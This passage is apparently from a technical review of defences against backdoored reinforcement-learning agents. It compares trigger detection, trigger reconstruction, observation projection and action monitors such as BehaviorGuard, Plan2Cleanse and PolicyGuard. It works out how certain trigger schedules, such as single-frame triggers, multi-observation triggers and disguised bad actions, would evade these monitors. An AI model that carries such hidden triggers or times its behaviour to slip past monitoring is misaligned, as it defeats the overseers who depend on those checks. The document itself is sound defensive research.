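The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged records that are poisoned, and recall, the share of poisoned records that the method flags. The F1 scores, apparently averaged over the two methods, were 0.12 on Hopper, 0.07 on Half-Cheetah, 0.21 on Walker2D and 0.34 in lane keeping. Flagging every record in a dataset that is 10% poisoned would give a precision of 0.1, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.18. If the tested data had that share of poisoned records, both methods were nearly useless on the robot tasks.

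Both methods normally examine one class of images at a time, such as all the pictures labelled "stop sign". Continuous torques have no such classes, and BAFFLE pairs its trigger with a different bad action in each situation. The poisoned records may therefore have little in common inside the network. The trigger schedule does not affect the search, because the search happens before anyone shows the agent a trigger.

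### Reconstructing the trigger

A developer without the training data can try to work out the trigger from the agent's behaviour. Neural Cleanse, another method from image classification, searches for the smallest patch that makes a network give a chosen answer for almost any input. It repeats the search for every possible answer. If one answer needs a much smaller patch than the others, that patch is probably a trigger.

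Neural Cleanse works best when the trigger always produces the same action. BAFFLE has no fixed target action, and Gong and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse couldn't recover its triggers. The treatment can also make an agent play worse. *Plan2Cleanse* reports that, in Breakout games limited to 550 timesteps, Neural Cleanse lowered a backdoored agent's score from 22.9 to 8.2 without a trigger and from 16.3 to 6.5 with one.

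Three methods designed for reinforcement learning use a similar approach:

- BIRD reconstructs a trigger and fine-tunes the agent to ignore it.
- PolicyCleanse trains an opponent to find sequences of moves that make the victim lose reward, then fine-tunes the victim against them.
- SHINE uses explanation techniques to find the timesteps and parts of the observation that contributed most to a failure, reconstructs the trigger from them, and retrains the agent.

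BIRD needs the agent's value network, as Guo and Huang (2026) point out in *PolicyGuard*, and a company that publishes an agent may not release that network. SHINE needs complete episodes, so it can't stop an attack in progress.

In tests by Yu and colleagues, BIRD and SHINE both recovered most of the lost score when the trigger was a simple patch. They did less well when the patch appeared in each corner of the screen in turn over four timesteps, and the bad behaviour started only afterwards. Yu and colleagues measure success with a recovery rate:

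recovery rate = (score with defence − score under attack) / (score without trigger − score under attack)

A rate of 1 means that the defence recovered all of the lost return. BIRD's average rate fell from 0.88 for ordinary attacks to 0.74 for the four-corner trigger, and SHINE's fell from 1.07 to 0.88. The averages for ordinary attacks include two-player and team games, so the comparison isn't exact.

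SHINE's results may also be hard to repeat. *Plan2Cleanse* leaves SHINE out of its comparison because the researchers couldn't reproduce the published improvements, even with the official code and advice from SHINE's first author.

### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

A developer can clean each observation before it reaches the policy, without changing the agent. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues proposed such a method in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It first collects observations from an environment known to be free of triggers and finds the directions in which they vary most, which form the safe subspace. During operation, it replaces each observation with the nearest point in that subspace.

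Suppose a robot has two speed sensors that always agree unless someone tampers with them. Clean observations are then pairs such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), which lie on a line. If the true observation is (2, 2) and a trigger changes it to (1, 3), the nearest point on the line is (2, 2), so projecting onto the line removes the trigger completely. If the trigger changes it to (2, 4) instead, the nearest point is (3, 3), so the sensors agree again but the robot gets a speed of 3 instead of 2.

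The method guarantees that the protected agent earns nearly as much with the trigger as without it, provided that the trigger acts only in directions outside the safe subspace and the developer has collected enough clean observations. The developer doesn't have to know the trigger or retrain the agent. The guarantee also assumes that a good policy can do without the discarded directions, which may not hold if a rare but important object, such as a small ball, appears in them.

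In principle, this defence should work equally well against any trigger schedule, from single-frame to persistent, because it treats every observation the same way and doesn't wait for evidence of an attack.

When Gong and colleagues applied the projection to BAFFLE, it recovered only part of the lost return. The returns they list from before the projection match those for single-frame triggers at an interval of 20, so this test doesn't cover persistent triggers either. The partial recovery on the robot tasks makes sense because Hopper's observation has only 11 numbers and a moving robot probably varies all of them, which leaves few directions to discard. BAFFLE's trigger also sets three velocities to ordinary values, so a triggered observation may already lie in or near the safe subspace.

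Results on Atari conflict. In Breakout, Yu and colleagues found that the projection reduced the agent's score without a trigger from 445 to 212, and that the protected agent scored 221 with the trigger present. *Plan2Cleanse* ranks the same defence first in its Breakout test under attack, with a score of 21.5, compared with the 22.9 that the agent scored without a trigger. Both studies gave the method similar amounts of clean data, up to 20,000 timesteps for Yu and colleagues and 12,000 for *Plan2Cleanse*. However, *Plan2Cleanse* stopped each game after 550 timesteps, which leaves less time for small errors in the observations to make the agent lose a life.

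Oddly, the projection's scores in the favourable comparison are identical with and without the trigger, to the last published digit, in both Pong and Breakout, and so are their standard deviations. This could happen if the researchers used the same random seeds and the projection removed every trace of the trigger. But BIRD's scores with and without the trigger are also identical, even though BIRD works differently.

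### Triggers that no single observation reveals

The projection and several older methods check one observation at a time. A trigger spread over several observations can pass these checks because each part looks normal.

In the job-scheduling attack described earlier, the most unusual job in the example trigger (158, 155.2, 248, 230) is only 2.4 standard deviations from the average. If job lengths are independent and normally distributed, about one ordinary job in 60 is at least as unusual, so a detector sensitive enough to catch this trigger would often raise false alarms.

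The jump from 155.2 to 248 is much rarer. Job lengths have a standard deviation of 20, so the difference between two independent job lengths has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 × √2 = 28.3. A jump of 92.8 is 3.3 standard deviations from that mean, and only about one pair in 1,000 differs by at least that much. Checking all four jobs together could be even more precise, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger would have to consider many possible patterns and couldn't tell how many observations to include.

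Another difficulty is that, with a sequential trigger or a recurrent policy, the bad behaviour may begin or continue after the trigger has gone, when the observations contain nothing to remove. A monitor that examines the agent's actions could still detect this behaviour.

### Watching for unusual actions

BehaviorGuard, the method Yu and colleagues propose, ignores the trigger and looks for changes in how the agent chooses its actions. The developer first runs the agent in a clean environment and records the average probability μ and standard deviation σ of each action. During operation, the method calculates a drift score at each timestep from the current probabilities p:

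drift = ½ × Σ [(p − μ) / σ]²

Suppose an agent normally moves left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the probabilities at one timestep are 0.9 and 0.1, both are two standard deviations from normal, and the drift is ½ × (2² + 2²) = 4. The method flags the timestep if its drift is higher than at 95% of clean timesteps.

Because the averages cover all situations together, an agent that correctly makes a rare emergency move may receive a high drift score, while a bad action that is common in normal play may receive a low one.

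BehaviorGuard intervenes only after five consecutive flags, to avoid reacting to isolated ones. It then has a 0.5 probability of replacing each action until the flags stop. The replacement is the action the agent took most often at the same timestep in clean episodes, regardless of the current observation. This may work in a game that always starts the same way, but a running robot could be at a different point in its stride at timestep 400 of every episode.

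These are some of the results over 1,000 episodes or games. The first three rows are scores and the last three are win rates:

| Task | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, BIRD | Trigger, SHINE | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 404 | 571 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 653 | 952 | 783 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | – | 17.9 | 18.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 47.2% | 47.8% |
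| Sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | 29.3% | 35.8% | 36.6% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 18.8% | 42.4% | 45.2% | 49.7% |

BehaviorGuard also had a recovery rate of 0.98 against the four-corner trigger, higher than BIRD or SHINE. Preparing the defence and running 1,000 Atari episodes took 35 minutes, compared with 1.3 hours for BIRD, 2.2 hours for the projection and 6.8 hours for SHINE. The undefended agent took 14 minutes. Most of BehaviorGuard's extra time went on collecting the clean averages, and monitoring added about 18% to the running time.

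These results are surprisingly good for a method that lets half of the flagged actions through. In Breakout, the agent protected by BehaviorGuard scored 518 with the trigger and 465 without it. This gap is far too large to be chance variation between episodes. Yu and colleagues attribute recovery rates above 1 to "regularization effects", but this doesn't explain why a protected agent would play better under attack.

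The Atari attacks follow TrojDRL, whose own tests show the trigger at almost every timestep. Such a schedule suits a method that waits for five flags in a row. Against a memoryless agent, other schedules should be harder to stop, even if the monitor recognises every bad action and never flags a normal one:

| Trigger schedule | Bad actions attempted | Bad actions carried out, on average |
|---|---|---|
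| Persistent, length 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Persistent, length 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Persistent, length 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 20 single frames, 50 timesteps apart | 20 | 20 |

These figures follow from the published rule, not from tests. The first four bad actions of a persistent trigger always go ahead, as do half of the rest. Single-frame triggers never produce five flags in a row, so BehaviorGuard wouldn't correct any of the actions they cause. When Yu and colleagues varied the number of flags required, a smaller number tended to cause premature corrections, while a larger number delayed the response too much.

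### Searching for triggers and planning around them

*Plan2Cleanse* describes a defence that looks for triggers before deployment and then intervenes when one appears. The defence is mainly for two-player games, where the trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent. It needs a simulator of the task but no access to the agent's network.

The search uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that builds a tree of possible moves and spends most of its effort on the most promising branches. Here, a promising branch is one in which the victim loses a lot of reward. Each simulation updates the estimated damage of a move:

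damage = reward lost now + γ × damage of the best next move found so far

If the victim loses 1 point immediately from a move and 5 from the best continuation, the estimated loss with γ = 0.99 is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. Because moves in these games are continuous, the program can't try them all. It chooses some at random and others near the most damaging move found so far.

The researchers compared this search with PolicyCleanse and with random moves, allowing each method up to 1,000 episodes. They also tested a simulated mobile network in which a malicious phone activates the backdoor. The table gives the share of searches that found at least one trigger:

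| Task | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

For the humanoids, any sequence of moves that made the victim fall counted as a trigger, even if the attacker had not planted it, so an ordinary weakness could have been mistaken for a backdoor. However, the same search found nothing in agents without a backdoor, which suggests that most of the triggers it found came from real backdoors.

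During a game, the defence checks whether each of the opponent's moves is close to a known trigger. If so, it simulates several possible responses a few timesteps ahead and chooses the best. In the humanoid race, the victim's win rate under the trigger rose from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for PolicyCleanse. An agent without a backdoor won only 47.0%, so planning may improve the agent's play in general as well as remove the effect of the trigger. In the ant race, PolicyCleanse had the higher win rate, at 40.3% compared with 31.3% for the planning defence.

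The defence can respond to the first suspicious move, before the opponent has completed the trigger. This could help with a recurrent policy, which may misbehave for the rest of the game once it has recognised the trigger. But the agent continues to observe the opponent while the planner replaces its actions. If the opponent finishes the sequence, the agent's recurrent state may retain the trigger when the planner returns control.

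Planning also takes a lot of computation. Correcting one timestep in the two races takes about 2,000 simulated timesteps (500 simulations of four timesteps each). A robot that acts every 0.05 seconds, as Half-Cheetah does, would have to simulate 40,000 timesteps per second to keep up. In the mobile network, a correction needs only about 50 simulated timesteps and took 26 milliseconds on an ordinary workstation.

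For Atari, the program divides the screen into 49 squares and erases each in turn. If erasing one square often changes the agent's action, that square probably contains the trigger. The trigger was present in 25% of frames in Pong and 20% in Breakout. If the researchers chose these frames at random, three quarters of the trigger's appearances in Pong lasted only one frame, which makes this the closest of the 2026 tests to a series of single-frame triggers. The defence raised the average result in Pong, where each episode ended after one point, from 0.03 to 0.95 (the maximum is 1), and the score in Breakout from 16.3 to 20.5. These results show that the defence can handle brief triggers when the trigger's location on the screen is known, although a larger than usual patch of 5 × 5 pixels reduced the Pong result to 0.75.

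### Measuring how unfamiliar a timestep is

PolicyGuard, Guo and Huang's method, scores each timestep by how much it differs from the agent's behaviour in a clean environment. It needs only the agent's observations and actions, and learns what is normal from 20,000 clean episodes of up to 200 timesteps.

A recurrent network first turns the history up to the current timestep into a list of numbers, h. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, then compares h with reference points from clean behaviour. With a single reference point at distance d, and leaving out some smaller terms, the uncertainty is

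uncertainty = 1 − (e^(−d²/2))²

The uncertainty is 0 at a distance of 0, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, and 0.98 at a distance of 2. A timestep unlike any in the clean episodes therefore has high uncertainty.

The model was designed for complete episodes, but a monitor has to produce a score before the episode ends. Guo and Huang therefore attach the endings of recorded episodes to the current history. They calculate the uncertainty with each ending and average the middle half of the results, so that a few unsuitable endings don't distort the score. Because the score depends on the history, it can in principle reveal a trigger spread over several observations.

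Guo and Huang measure detection with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered timestep scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. PolicyGuard averaged 0.856 on three Atari games and 0.859 on four two-player games. SHINE averaged 0.819 on the Atari games and 0.796 on the two-player games, even though it was allowed to use the complete episodes. An older method, STRIP, did better on Atari with 0.900, but it needs the agent's action probabilities.

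PolicyGuard also worked when the attacker added the backdoor as a separate program that takes control when the trigger appears. Against this kind of backdoor, STRIP did no better than guessing.

Guo and Huang also tested attackers who knew about PolicyGuard and tried to disguise the bad actions as normal ones to evade it, in two of the two-player games. The agent didn't learn the backdoor at the usual poisoning rate of 20%. It did learn it at rates above 40%, but it also played worse without the trigger and its bad actions became easier to detect.

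These tests use an unusual trigger schedule, in which the trigger has a 20% chance of appearing at each timestep and then stays until the game ends. They therefore don't test PolicyGuard against triggers that last a single frame. Guo and Huang varied how long the opponent performs the trigger in two-player games, from 5 to 20 timesteps, and report an AUROC above 0.85 at every length in the ant race and You Shall Not Pass. The ant race figures conflict with their main results for that game, which are 0.766 for the ordinary attack and 0.827 for the separate program.

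PolicyGuard detects bad timesteps but doesn't correct the agent's actions, so there is no recovered return to report. Guo and Huang suggest combining the detector with SHINE or switching to a safe default action.

### The value of a fast response

The results from BAFFLE give a rough estimate of how much loss a fast monitor could prevent. On Half-Cheetah, the average agent lost 9% of its benign return to a persistent trigger of length 5, 33% to one of length 10 and 58% to one of length 20. If an attacker shows the trigger for 20 timesteps but a monitor restores control as good as the agent's own after five, the loss should be about 9% instead of 58%, so the monitor prevents 84% of the damage. If it needs ten timesteps, it prevents only 43%.

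The benefit is smaller in tasks where a few bad actions can cause a fall or a crash. This table applies the same reasoning to the published average drops in normalised return:

| Task | Drop, trigger length 5 | Drop, trigger length 20 | Share of the drop prevented by a response after 5 timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 10.5% | 53.9% | 81% |
| Walker2D | 26.0% | 64.7% | 60% |
| CARLA lane keeping | 22.4% | 47.4% | 53% |
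| Hopper | 44.2% | 63.2% | 30% |

On Hopper, five timesteps last only 0.04 seconds, and many of the agents have probably started to fall by then. A monitor there would have to prevent the first few bad actions or use a controller that can recover from a stumble.

None of the 2026 methods has a published response time to compare with these figures, but their rules and tests give some idea of how quickly they act. BehaviorGuard can't act before the fifth flagged timestep, and because it then corrects only half of the actions, its first correction comes at the sixth on average. If the planning defence has already found the trigger, it can respond to the opponent's first suspicious move. Guo and Huang score PolicyGuard on the first four timesteps after the trigger appears, because their backdoored agents usually needed at least 7 consecutive bad actions to fail in Atari and 10 in the two-player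 games. Agents don't always have that margin, as the Hopper results show, and an attacker who waits for the right moment in Breakout may need only one bad action to make the agent lose a life.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a fast and reliable alarm either. Against Q-Incept, the attack that alters recorded actions, PolicyGuard flagged 75.3% of triggered timesteps in Pong and 10.1% of normal ones. A developer could reduce false alarms by waiting for several flags in a row, at the cost of a slower response. If errors at different timesteps were independent, the trade-off would look like this:

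| Flags in a row needed | Chance of an alarm within 5 triggered timesteps | False alarms in 1,000 normal timesteps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 101 |
| 2 | 91% | 10 |
| 3 | 64% | 1 |
| 5 | 24% | 0.01 |

Real errors probably aren't independent, because one unusual but harmless situation can last for many timesteps. False alarms would then be more common than the lower rows suggest.

False alarms matter because most episodes contain no attack. If a monitor with these error rates protected Half-Cheetah, and each false alarm made the robot stand still for 20 timesteps, each one would reduce the return by about 77 points. With two flags in a row, ten false alarms would reduce it by about 770 points per episode, more than the 463 points that the average agent loses to 20 single-frame triggers at an interval of 50. With three flags, the loss would fall to about 77 points, and stopping a 20-timestep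 trigger in time would save about 1,890 points. The monitor would do so only 64% of the time, so it would raise the average return only if more than about 6% of episodes contained such an attack. A developer may accept a lower average return to prevent a crash. A fallback that keeps the robot running would make the monitor worthwhile at a much lower rate of attack.
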